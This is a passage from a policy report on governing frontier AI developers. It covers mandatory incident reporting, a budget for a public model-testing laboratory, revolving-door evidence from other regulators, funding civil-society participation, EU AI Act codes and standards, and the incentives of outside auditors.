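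A developer can't end these duties by withdrawing its cooperation, but the reports contain only the developer's own account. Neither law requires the developer to give the state a model to test. The developer also makes the first judgement about whether an event counts as a reportable incident. Under SB 53 the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company above the law's $500 million threshold.

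Compulsory reports and public testing would work better together. Suppose a law required a developer to list all 50 of its safety tests with their results, and the developer misreported 5 of them. A public laboratory that repeated 10 tests chosen at random would have a 69 per cent chance of picking at least one of the five. The laboratory would need the complete list to know what to repeat, and without repeat tests the developer would run little risk by misreporting results.

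US federal policy has moved partway towards mandatory rules. On 9 October 2026, Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. But the administration has also asked leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact and hasn't explained how it will monitor them, ABC News reported.

### What a team of 30 would cost

The following budget is for 30 evaluators in Washington. It uses the 2026 federal pay scale, which caps pay for most staff at about $197,000, and typical late-2025 list prices for computing.

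| Item | Basis | Annual cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Salaries | 12 people at $144,000, 12 at $169,000 and 6 at $197,000 | $4.9 million |
| Benefits | 36% of salaries | $1.8 million |
| Rented computing | 80 Nvidia H100 chips at $3 an hour each, all year | $2.1 million |
| Use of closed models | 12 models at $150,000 each | $1.8 million |
| Outside specialists | 4,000 hours at $150 | $0.6 million |
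| Isolated network, secure rooms and clearances | Assumed | $1.0 million |
| Total | | $12.2 million |

The chips are for open-weight models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, and a server with eight of these chips has 640 gigabytes of memory. Each copy therefore needs two servers, and the team could run five copies at once.

The $150,000 for each closed model assumes 300 tasks with ten attempts at each. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text. If an attempt uses 5 million input tokens at $5 per million and 1 million output tokens at $25 per million, it costs $50, and 3,000 attempts cost $150,000. Tests with longer tasks could easily cost several times as much.

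The total is more than CAISI's budget and about 60 per cent of the $20 million a year that the House committee's bill would authorize. According to Roll Call, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many top technical experts CAISI could hire.

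Pay would probably be the hardest part. In 2025 Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs at $315,000 to $560,000. Paying all 30 evaluators even the lower figure would add about $6 million a year, including benefits. AISI has attracted strong staff for less, using special allowances to raise its advertised packages to as much as £145,000. This suggests that some specialists will accept lower pay for interesting work and early access to models, so losing that access would also make hiring harder. Hiring people from the companies they will test creates conflicts of interest that need specific rules.

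### Whether capacity reduces industry influence

In theory, technical expertise inside government should reduce industry's influence over rules. Nolan McCarty's chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book models a legislature that decides whether to let an agency regulate an industry. The agency wants to serve the public but knows less than the firm about what each policy would do. As the subject becomes more complex, the agency relies more on the firm, and the rules move closer to what the firm would have chosen, even without bribery. Eventually regulation changes so little that the legislature may as well leave the industry unregulated. Better experts in the agency would make the firm's knowledge less valuable and regulation worthwhile again.

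The most direct evidence comes from state legislatures. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014) studied model bills written by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that brings together companies and mostly conservative legislators. Legislators relied on these bills more where they had less time and fewer staff to write their own. States differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish how much of the extra reliance was due to staffing. The finding fits Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as free labour.

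Bank supervision provides something closer to an experiment. In 1983 the regulator of US savings banks moved a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of the supervisory staff stayed behind. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) found that supervision in the region dropped sharply, and that its savings banks took more risks and failed more often than similar ones elsewhere. Unusual risk at those banks did not prompt the move, so the loss of supervisors is a good explanation for the increased risk-taking and failures. The study measures the banks' behaviour rather than their influence over the regulator, but influence over rules matters to the public mainly because of its effect on behaviour.

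Technical capacity isn't enough by itself. The New York Fed had plenty of skilled supervisors before the financial crisis, but they deferred to the banks. The FCC had the facts it needed about the Hush-A-Phone and still ruled for AT&T. Hiring more engineers would help an agency that doesn't understand a company's claims much more than one that understands them but is unwilling to challenge them.

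### Losing the capacity

CAISI's recent history shows how quickly political direction can weaken a technical body. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Fall, resigned after three months and that the head of CAISI's parent agency took over as acting director. By August CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress wanted to know why. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House had also decided not to release its framework for evaluating frontier models.

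In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to two presidential appointees, one of them the national cyber director, whose office had asked developers to withhold their models from AISI. Supporters told ABC News that the move could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry.

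There is no public evidence that anyone has suppressed a finding for a company. But unpublished results still matter because, in Laffont and Tirole's model, an agency that learns more also has more to hide. When CAISI published its results, outsiders could at least compare them with the developers' claims. A statute could require CAISI to publish a summary of every test within, say, 90 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and to explain any delay to Congress. The statute could also give the director a fixed term.

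Congress voted on OTA's funding every year, and one hostile majority was enough to close it. A levy on developers would provide steadier funding, but it can make the tester dependent on the companies it tests. Company fees fund much of the US Food and Drug Administration's drug reviews, and von Knebel links this to faster approvals and more drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. A fixed levy that companies owe whatever the tester finds would be safer than a fee for each test, especially if Congress set the rate for several years at a time.

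Skills also go out of date. If open-weight models catch up with closed ones in 4 to 7 months, a laboratory that revises its tests once a year may still report that only a few companies have a dangerous capability when anyone can download a model that has it. Evaluators need time for their own research, and the laboratory should retire tests that every new model passes. Sharing tools reduces the cost of keeping up. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use. But if they all run the same tests too, they may all miss the same problem, so each laboratory should spend part of its budget on tests that nobody else runs.

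## Hiring from industry and limiting the revolving door

A public laboratory that tests AI models will recruit many of its specialists from the companies it tests, and will later lose many to the same companies, a pattern known as the revolving door. A recruit from industry knows how companies work, but may also be loyal to a former employer. An official who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it. But if companies want to hire people who know the rules well, an official can show that knowledge by enforcing the rules strictly.

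### Patent examiners and their future employers

The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where many examiners leave after a few years for law firms that file patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million applications to the examiner who decided each one and the firm that filed it. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms.

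Better applications from those firms probably don't explain the gap, because the office assigns applications almost at random within each specialist unit, and the gap remained when the study compared each examiner's decisions across firms. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms in the same postcode as their future employer, where they might also have found work. The extra leniency towards future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 points in weak years. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations, which suggests that these patents were of lower quality.

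### Lawyers, bank supervisors and lobbyists

Lawyers at the SEC, the US securities regulator, seem to behave differently. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 of them through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Those who left for law firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. Damages were 28 per cent higher when a lawyer's later firm was at the 75th percentile for SEC specialization than when it was in the middle of the range. Some outcomes were weaker for lawyers based in Washington, who had better access to senior officials. Recruits from private law firms got similar results to their colleagues, which is some evidence, from a smaller sample, against the worry about loyalty.

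The study covers only what happened after the SEC filed charges, so it would miss any investigation that a lawyer dropped as a favour. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times in *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC* that his group had found contacts between current and former staff long before litigation.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for US bank regulators. More of them left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what one would expect if banks mainly rewarded leniency. However, banks under pressure also need more people who understand the rules, so these totals can't show whether particular supervisors did favours.

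Financial firms that hire former regulators seem to gain expertise. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) found that firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5 per cent of its average in the quarter after a hire. They found little sign of lower fines, though they could see only publicly disclosed enforcement.

Clients pay more for lobbyists with access to politicians. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by 24 per cent, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. Their skills had not changed, so the loss reflects the value of the connection.

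### Why the results differ

Employers want different things from former officials. A law firm that fights the SEC needs good litigators, and an SEC lawyer can prove that skill by winning large damages. A patent firm has less use for an examiner's toughness. Supervision also differs, since a court case leaves a public record, while a patent examiner decides largely alone and a busy supervisor usually signs the decision.

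The patent study also compared how the same examiner treated a future employer and everyone else. Patents from examiners who later left for law firms received 6 to 9 per cent more citations than their colleagues' patents, so on average these examiners looked better, even though they favoured particular firms. A study of SEC lawyers' average results could miss this kind of favouritism.

US law restricts senior officials' contact with their old agency for a year after they leave, but only if they earned above a certain salary. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023), a study of the whole federal workforce, found that staff at 33 agencies clustered just below that salary, giving up an average of $6,400 to stay there. When the restriction first applied to the SEC in 2014, enforcement activity rose among the attorneys it covered. This adds to the evidence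 of leniency, since it suggests that the hope of an outside job had been holding them back.

A regulator should therefore worry most about decisions that one official makes in private about a likely employer. At an AI agency, deciding whether to pursue a reported incident carries more of this risk than running a test and publishing the result. Few other employers pay AI specialists as well as the developers do, so an official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient towards all of them.

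### What waiting periods achieve

The US waiting period bars former officials from contacting their old agency, but they can still join a developer the next day and tell colleagues whom to call and what to say. *Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023) studies former congressional officials who join lobbying firms without registering as lobbyists. A waiting period that applies only above a certain salary is also easy to avoid. Congress has such a threshold for its own staff, and *Sorting for K Street* (Wirsching) shows that staff kept their pay below it.

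Stricter revolving-door laws may discourage good candidates. Law and Long (2011), in *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners*, found that commissioners in states with such laws had less expertise and served shorter terms. Law and Long (2012) used differences in states' adoption dates to estimate the effect on electricity prices, and found that the laws lowered industrial prices only temporarily and had no effect on what households paid. Prices are an incomplete measure of capture, but these are poor results for a policy that also seems to reduce expertise.

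For AI specialists, the effect on recruitment could be much larger. Suppose an evaluator earns $190,000 a year in government, could earn $600,000 at a developer, and plans to serve for three years. The government is considering banning evaluators from working for any developer for two years after they leave. The evaluator's best job outside the industry would pay $250,000 a year.

| | No ban | Two-year ban |
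| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay lost during three years of service | $1.23 million | $1.23 million |
| Pay lost while waiting | None | $700,000 |
| Total cost of serving | $1.23 million | $1.93 million |
| Willing recruits out of 100 | 59 | 36 |
| Value of a favour to a developer | $175,000 | $105,000 |

The recruitment figures are based on 100 hypothetical qualified candidates, with the most that each would give up for public service spread evenly between zero and $3 million. The last row is based on a hypothetical evaluator who looks five years ahead and whose chance of a developer job rises by ten percentage points if they do a favour. Under these assumptions, the ban reduces both the temptation and the number of recruits by about two-fifths. A six-month ban would reduce each by about a tenth.

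To compensate recruits for the ban, the government would need to raise the evaluator's salary by about $233,000 a year, to more than twice the usual federal maximum. Higher pay without a ban is easier to justify, because it attracts recruits and makes a developer's offer less tempting.

A narrower ban could cover only companies whose models the evaluator had recently tested. It would rule out fewer future jobs, but evaluators would still have a reason to please every other developer.

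Better detection of lenient officials looks more promising than a longer contact restriction. In a model that Kalmenovitz and colleagues fitted to federal data, extending the restriction to two years cut leniency by 0.5 per cent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 per cent. Doubling the chance of catching lenient officials cut leniency by 50 per cent and the supply of recruits by 4.1 per cent. Detection therefore reduced leniency about three times as much for each recruit lost. These estimates don't include the cost of the extra checking.

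An AI laboratory could make favoritism easier to detect by assigning models to evaluators at random and having a second evaluator repeat some of the tests. A public register of job moves would then let outsiders check whether departing staff had been more lenient toward their next employer. Researchers currently have to piece such moves together. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo searched company filings by hand and found that 495 of 6,430 directors and executives at the largest US listed companies had come from government (*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). More than a third of the 495 had moved within two years.

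### Moves between AI developers and governments

Recusal, or withdrawing from decisions that affect a particular company, is the usual remedy when an official has worked for that company or is discussing a job there. US ethics rules require it while an official negotiates for a job, according to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*. Recusal is a small burden for a large agency but a heavy one for a small agency that oversees few companies.

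The US testing centre, CAISI, lost its director, Collin Burns, within days of his appointment in April 2026. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and recusal from matters involving both companies would have kept him out of much of the centre's most important work. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites a report in The Hill that the White House removed Burns because of his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. If so, the White House may have been concerned more about politics than about bias in testing.

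People have also moved from government to industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, joined Anthropic in 2025. The institute had signed testing agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI under Kelly, so the agreements themselves are not a sign of favouritism.

In October 2025 Rishi Sunak, whose government had set up the UK's testing institute, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. The UK's appointments committee told him not to lobby the government until two years after he left office. The committee had no power to punish breaches, and the government closed it that month.

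In August 2026 Anthropic hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its head of global affairs, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (2026). Cuéllar had been one of the three leaders of the expert group whose report shaped California's SB 53. A waiting period for government staff would probably not have applied, because Cuéllar was an outside adviser. The report supported third-party checks, so it is weak evidence of a favour to Anthropic.

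### Officials who keep their shares

Shares can create a conflict of interest even for an official who never leaves government. If a recruit keeps $2 million of a developer's shares, a 10 per cent rise in their price is worth $200,000, more than a year's salary for most federal staff. Selling the shares removes the conflict but can bring a large tax bill. US law lets permanent officials postpone the tax when they sell to comply with ethics rules, but it excludes "special government employees", temporary officials who generally work no more than 130 days a year. Extending this relief to them would make it fairer to require them to sell.

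David Sacks, who held such a temporary post at the White House, sold some investments and received ethics waivers that let him work on AI policy while keeping other investments. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had stakes in 449 companies with ties to AI, though he denied any conflict of interest. A waiver should list the holdings it covers and the decisions they could affect, so that outsiders can check the claim that the holdings are too small to matter.

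Sacks's holdings gave him a motive to favour the industry, but that doesn't show they changed policy. He left the role in March 2026, and Axios's *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes another official, Ryan Baasch, continuing the same work, including the effort to override state AI laws. This suggests the policy had wider support in the administration. Sacks moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which is preparing a study of AI risks for Trump, according to ABC News. The council's members should therefore disclose their AI holdings before they advise on AI.

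### Staff whom outsiders pay

Some people work in government while a foundation, university or company pays them. A 1970 US law lets universities and some non-profit groups lend staff to federal agencies, and congressional offices take fellows on outside stipends. These arrangements give short-staffed offices expertise they could not otherwise afford but, like lobbyists' free labour, can also influence which problems the offices work on.

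Politico reported in 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was placing AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Critics said the fellows would steer attention towards catastrophic risks and towards licensing rules that suit large developers. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Horizon has said that its funders do not direct the fellows' work. In 2022, Politico reported that a foundation set up by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google with investments in AI, indirectly paid two members of the White House science office.

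These funders should face the same test as a company. The published reports about Horizon and Schmidt establish the funding, but they do not show that a fellow's work changed a rule or that the public was worse off as a result. Sincere belief is not a defence against a finding of harm, whether a donor believes in AI risk or an executive believes that regulation slows progress.

A donor who funds agency fellows can bias a rule even without a stake in AI companies, and a fellow may hope the same donor will fund their next job. This influence falls outside the definition of regulatory capture because it doesn't come from the regulated industry. Agencies can reduce both risks by choosing fellows themselves, paying them from a pooled fund and publishing who contributes to it. Fellows should also stay out of decisions that affect their donors' investments or advocacy campaigns.

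An engineer on loan from a developer needs stricter limits, because they already have a job to return to. The agency could ask the engineer to explain how a system works, but should exclude them from decisions about the developer or its competitors.

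## Giving civil society a funded and structured part in rule-making

Conflict-of-interest rules can keep a developer's employees out of an agency's decisions, but they don't bring in anyone to argue the other side. Most agencies rely on an open invitation to comment for that. A small charity has the same right to respond as a company worth a trillion dollars, but fewer resources to write something an agency can use.

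Suppose an agency proposes a test for AI systems that screen job applicants. A useful comment might take 200 hours of a statistician's time and 50 of a lawyer's, or $75,000 at $300 an hour. That is a minor expense for a developer with $50 million of sales at stake, but it is 7.5 per cent of a civil rights group's $1 million annual budget. Many groups don't take part. In Coglianese's study, national environmental groups stayed out of more than half of the EPA rules.

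Civil-society groups that take part in rule-making can contribute well. On the federal AI dockets, their comments cited more sources than business comments of the same length. But large numbers of supporters can't replace paid experts, as the FCC's millions of fake comments showed. The theory of opposed advocates also suggests that paying for a missing opponent would help the agency learn the facts, as well as make the process fairer.

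### Paying groups case by case

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's private electricity and gas companies, has funded opposing experts since the 1980s. A group that represents customers and can show financial hardship tells the commission early in a case that it plans to claim its costs. It pays its own lawyers and experts until the decision. The commission then awards it compensation for work that made a "substantial contribution" to the outcome. The utility pays the award and recovers the money from its customers, but has no say in which groups receive awards.

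Payments can be large and slow to arrive. CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) shows that in January 2026 The Utility Reform Network, a customers' group, was still waiting for $3.09 million it had claimed 11 months earlier for its work on a set of related cases. State law generally gives the commission 75 days. In August, at least eight claims dating from November 2024 to February 2025, worth almost $1.5 million, were still with CPUC staff. Five of them came from one group, the Green Power Institute.

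This design favours groups that already have money. If a new group spends $100,000 on a case and has a 60 per cent chance of full compensation, its expected compensation is $60,000, which may arrive more than a year later. A large group can spread that risk over many cases. Because the commission decides what counts as a contribution, groups also have some reason to avoid arguments it is likely to reject.

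California's separate programme for insurance paid Consumer Watchdog $1,427,280.80 in 2025, about 97 per cent of the total and more than double the group's 2024 amount, according to Araullo in *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows*. The group's founder wrote the ballot measure that created the programme, and an insurance trade association told PropertyCasualty360 (2026) that the group had a monopoly on a "cash cow". At the group's rate of roughly $650 an hour, however, the 2025 payments covered about 2,200 hours of work, slightly more than one person's full-time year. The state's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, has proposed spreading the money among more recipients, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. That would reduce the state's reliance on one group's view of what consumers want.

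A 1975 law let the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) spend up to $1 million a year of taxpayers' money to fund participants in its rule-making who couldn't afford to take part and who represented an interest that nobody else would represent adequately. Groups used the money in proceedings on subjects such as funeral homes and children's advertising. Critics complained that much of it went to a few groups that already agreed with the FTC's staff. Congress limited the payments in 1980, during a wider backlash against the agency's rules, and later repealed the programme.

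The critics' objection to the design was reasonable, even if the funded groups supplied good evidence, because an agency that chooses which groups to fund can favor those likely to support it. A panel outside the agency could choose the recipients instead, with money from a levy on the industry.

### Permanent advocates

Most US states also have a public office that represents utility customers. Its lawyers, accountants and engineers receive a salary whether or not the commission agrees with them, so the office can take on cases it might lose. The money often comes from a charge on utilities, which they pass on to customers.

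In October 2025, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) considered the refunds that the utility PG&E would owe STACK Infrastructure, a data-centre developer. Other customers risked paying for equipment the data centre did not use enough, so the commission capped each year's refund at 75 per cent of the net revenue from the developer and extended the refund period from 10 years to 15. California's Public Advocates Office supported these changes as necessary protection, according to Energy Central's *CPUC Voting Meeting Results from October 30, 2025*.

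The office's support doesn't prove that it caused the changes, but studies that compare many cases suggest that advocates influence outcomes. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014) found that in US electricity rate reviews from 1980 to 2007, commissions allowed utilities lower profits in states with a consumer advocate, though those states may have been tougher on utilities anyway. Littlechild (2009) found that settlements involving Florida's consumer advocate accounted for most of the value of rate reductions in the state.

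Lower utility profits help customers only up to a point, since a utility that earns too little may neglect its network. An advocate whose job is to keep today's bills down may also give too little weight to safety or the environment. A single office for AI would have to represent workers, users and people at risk from accidents, whose interests can conflict.

In 2010, 22 members of the European Parliament from several parties complained that they heard far more from banks than from anyone else on financial rules, and called for an organization to counter the banks' lobbying. Finance Watch, a private organization, opened in Brussels in 2011. Its members include consumer groups, trade unions and charities, and it refuses money from the financial industry. It hired people who had worked in finance and could read a proposal on derivatives as closely as a bank's lobbyist could.

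Finance Watch relies on foundations and on grants from the EU, whose institutions it tries to influence. A 2017 law provided up to €6 million over four years for it and Better Finance, an investors' group. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory estimated in 2014 that the financial industry spent more than €120 million a year lobbying the EU, about 80 times the annual grant for both groups. Finance Watch gave legislators technical arguments they could use against the banks, but its effect on the final laws is hard to separate from that of the public anger that followed the financial crisis.

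### A third party with the regulator's powers

In their 1991 article *Tripartism*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued that an inspector who cooperates with a willing company usually gets better results than one who prosecutes every fault, but that a close working relationship also makes capture easier. They wanted to keep the cooperation and have public-interest groups watch it as a third party, which would give those groups much more than funding.

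The public-interest group would have the right to see all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and have the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute. If a drone maker showed the regulator that its drone had failed seven of ten tests, and the two privately agreed on a weak remedy, the group would know about the failures and could go to court.

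A company could capture the civil society group as well as the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the group's role contestable, so that a group that becomes too lenient can lose its place to a rival. Capture also becomes harder because the company has to win over both the regulator and the group. If it has a 20 per cent chance with each, and the chances are independent, it has a 4 per cent chance of winning over both. But the chances won't be independent if the regulator chooses a group it finds agreeable, or if both hope for money from the company. And a rival can expose a lenient group only if it has access to much of the same information.

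An overzealous group could cause the opposite problem by suing over agreements that serve the public. One way to manage this risk comes from workplace safety in the Australian state of Victoria, where elected safety representatives can issue a notice requiring an employer to fix a hazard, but the employer can ask a government inspector to review the notice.

For AI, the right to see the regulator's files would be the hardest to grant, because the files might reveal security flaws or dangerous instructions. A civil society group could instead nominate a few specialists with security clearance to read the files and report whether the regulator's conclusions follow from them.

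### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act leaves much of the detail of its rules on general-purpose models to a code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. The European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest* (2024) invited civil society, academics and rights holders, as well as companies, to help draw up the code. Euronews (2025) reported that thirteen experts wrote the drafts and took feedback from about 1,000 participants.

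By headcount, the companies that build the models were heavily outnumbered, and Google complained about this to the European Commission in January 2025. But the AI Act gives model providers the leading role in drawing up the code and everyone else a supporting one, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, used interviews with insiders and lobbying papers to describe the difference:

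| | Model providers | Civil society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dedicated meetings with the chairs | Many workshops during the drafting | One workshop, after the third draft |
| Participants | 15 US companies made up nearly half of the workshop list | Belonged to a group of about 350 other organizations |
| Questions | Direct discussion with the chairs | Submitted in advance; the AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes |
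| Minutes of the provider workshops | Attended in person | Did not receive them, despite a commitment to share them |

At the civil-society workshop, officials told the groups that only minor changes were still possible. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that leading US companies later met privately with the Commission and that only they saw the latest version of the text.

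The European Commission describes the process as inclusive and transparent. It says it invited providers to separate workshops because they were the code's "main addressees", and that all participants could comment in working groups or in writing within two weeks. A think tank participant called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. The Commission had good reason to ask companies whether a proposed test was workable, but that doesn't explain why others couldn't read the minutes.

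The clearest sign of influence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk instead of one that every provider must assess. The third draft made that change, though the drafters may have found the argument persuasive or responded to pressure from the US government. The third draft was not final. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, told IAPP, in *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, that legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that providers had won "important concessions".

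Equal access would not have removed the companies' main source of power, their ability to refuse to sign. Twenty-four providers have signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has not. A regulator negotiating a voluntary code can weaken the threat of refusal by preparing a compulsory rule to apply if the talks fail. The AI Act allowed the Commission to do this if the code was late or inadequate.

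Euronews reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They said the consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process had conflicts of interest. One of the firms, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft. Insiders said that the consultancies reviewed or summarized written comments for the drafters. Such ties don't prove that anyone distorted a summary, but an agency could avoid the suspicion by having its own staff write the summaries and letting commenters check that their comments were summarized accurately.

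### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The AI Act relies on technical standards for high-risk AI systems. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them in a joint committee called JTC 21. Once the Commission approves a standard, the law presumes that a company following it has complied.

The EU's Regulation 1025/2012 funds four organizations to take part in standard-setting of all kinds. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the yearly grants averaged €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, €1.37 million for the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), or about €4.2 million in total. ETUC's grant would pay for roughly four specialists at €90,000 each, and they would have to cover every industry in which workers use machines or chemicals.

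The funding has given these organizations a real presence in standard-setting. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and Small Business Standards leads the group responsible for risk management. ETUC leads a group on inclusiveness, which reviews ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) that helps outsiders follow the work. But the four funded organizations can't vote on the standards. National standards bodies hold the votes, and a multinational can join several of them through its local offices.

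The critics and the Commission disagree about who sits on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 members, mainly through LinkedIn. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, which together made up 55 per cent. Academics and think tanks made up 16 per cent and civil society 9 per cent. The count was incomplete, since the Commission put the total at more than 200. The Commission cites a March 2025 committee questionnaire, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half.

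Both figures could describe the same committee, because if the 24 consultants in the critics' sample called themselves independent, the companies' share would fall to 38 per cent and everyone else's would rise to 62. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on whom the consultants work for, and they do not have to say. Participants must keep one another's names and employers confidential, and the Commission says it has no access to records of the experts' employers. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that seven people from different countries had voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager.

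The Commission argues that industry should have a central role because the work needs technical specialists and companies are the main users of the standards. In February 2025 its staff also reviewed every draft and rejected an international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet the AI Act's quality-management requirement. That standard mainly covers risks to the organization, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. An expert involved in both the European and international committees said that companies could have used the international definition of risk to balance people's rights against profit, and that nobody had challenged it internationally.

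This is good evidence that an outside check can catch a biased definition, but it doesn't show that the funded groups caught it. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but suggested ways to make the standards bodies more open (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Publishing each expert's employer and each consultant's clients would be the most useful change, because no one can enforce balance without that information.

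### The AI Act's advisory forum

The AI Act also created an advisory forum that must by law balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applications, for two-year terms. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) counts 36 members from organizations registered as non-profit, about a fifth of the total. ECNL, a legal group that supports non-profits, has a seat and would like more seats for similar groups. The other four-fifths include academics as well as industry.

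The forum started late. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). Meanwhile, the EU worked on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk systems, and on amendments to the Act, without the forum's advice. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that in November the members adopted rules of procedure and elected two chairs, one from a digital rights group and one from a data analytics company. Sharing the chairs between civil society and industry may help to offset their unequal numbers in the forum.

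The forum gives opinions when the European Commission or the board of national authorities asks for them, so those two bodies set its agenda. Agenda-setting was the form of industry influence that most worried AI policy experts.

The United States has had a similar rule since 1972. Federal advisory committees must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view they represent, but the law provides no method for counting them, and courts have often been reluctant to count them themselves. A balance rule is easier to enforce if it sets a numerical limit, such as one-third of the seats for people paid by the regulated industry.

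### A procedure for the next rule

An agency could combine these devices in five steps:

1. *Invite opponents before drafting.* When staff first consult a company about a planned rule, they should contact a group with the opposite interest in the same week and send it the same papers. The evidence for this is indirect. The EPA's emissions rules and the EU code both show outsiders arriving after much of the text had settled, but neither shows what an earlier invitation would have changed.

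2. *Fund technical help.* The agency should pay part of the cost in advance, so that small groups can afford to start, and let an outside panel choose the recipients. This step has the best evidence behind it, from the studies of utility consumer advocates. Those advocates work on similar cases year after year, so a one-off grant to a group new to AI would probably achieve less.

3. *Balance seats by interest.* Consultants should declare their clients, and employees of one company should count as one interest even if they represent different countries. Haeder and Yackee's results suggest that it matters whether business lobbyists face opponents, though they studied White House review rather than committee seats.

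4. *Log meetings.* The agency should publish its note of each contact within two weeks. There is little evidence that logs change rules by themselves, but they are cheap, and they let excluded groups reply while the text is still open.

5. *Give reasons for rejecting evidence.* A duty to reply is weak on its own, as Love's study of US agencies showed. It would matter more if the agency had to identify the data it relied on instead, and if the group could challenge that choice in court with funding for an expert.

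## Choosing, paying and checking outside auditors and self-regulatory bodies

An expert who challenges the evidence behind a rule will often find that it came from an outside auditor. In most industries the company hires its own auditor and can replace it. Five choices largely decide whether such a checker is independent:

- who selects it
- who pays it
- who writes the standard it applies
- who rechecks its work
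- what it may publish

How often a regulator needs to recheck an auditor's reports depends partly on who chooses and pays the auditor. Suppose a drone auditor earns a profit of $100,000 a year from one client and expects to keep it for five more years. An honest report that fails the client's drone would lose the client, and so cost the auditor $500,000. A false pass, if discovered, would cost it a licence worth $5 million. If the regulator rechecks one report in 20 and always spots a false one, lying has an expected cost of $250,000, so the auditor is better off lying. Rechecking one report in five raises that expected cost to $1 million, which is more than the auditor would lose by being honest. If the regulator instead assigns the auditor and fixes its fee, an honest report costs the auditor nothing, so even occasional rechecks may be enough unless the company offers a bribe.

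### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

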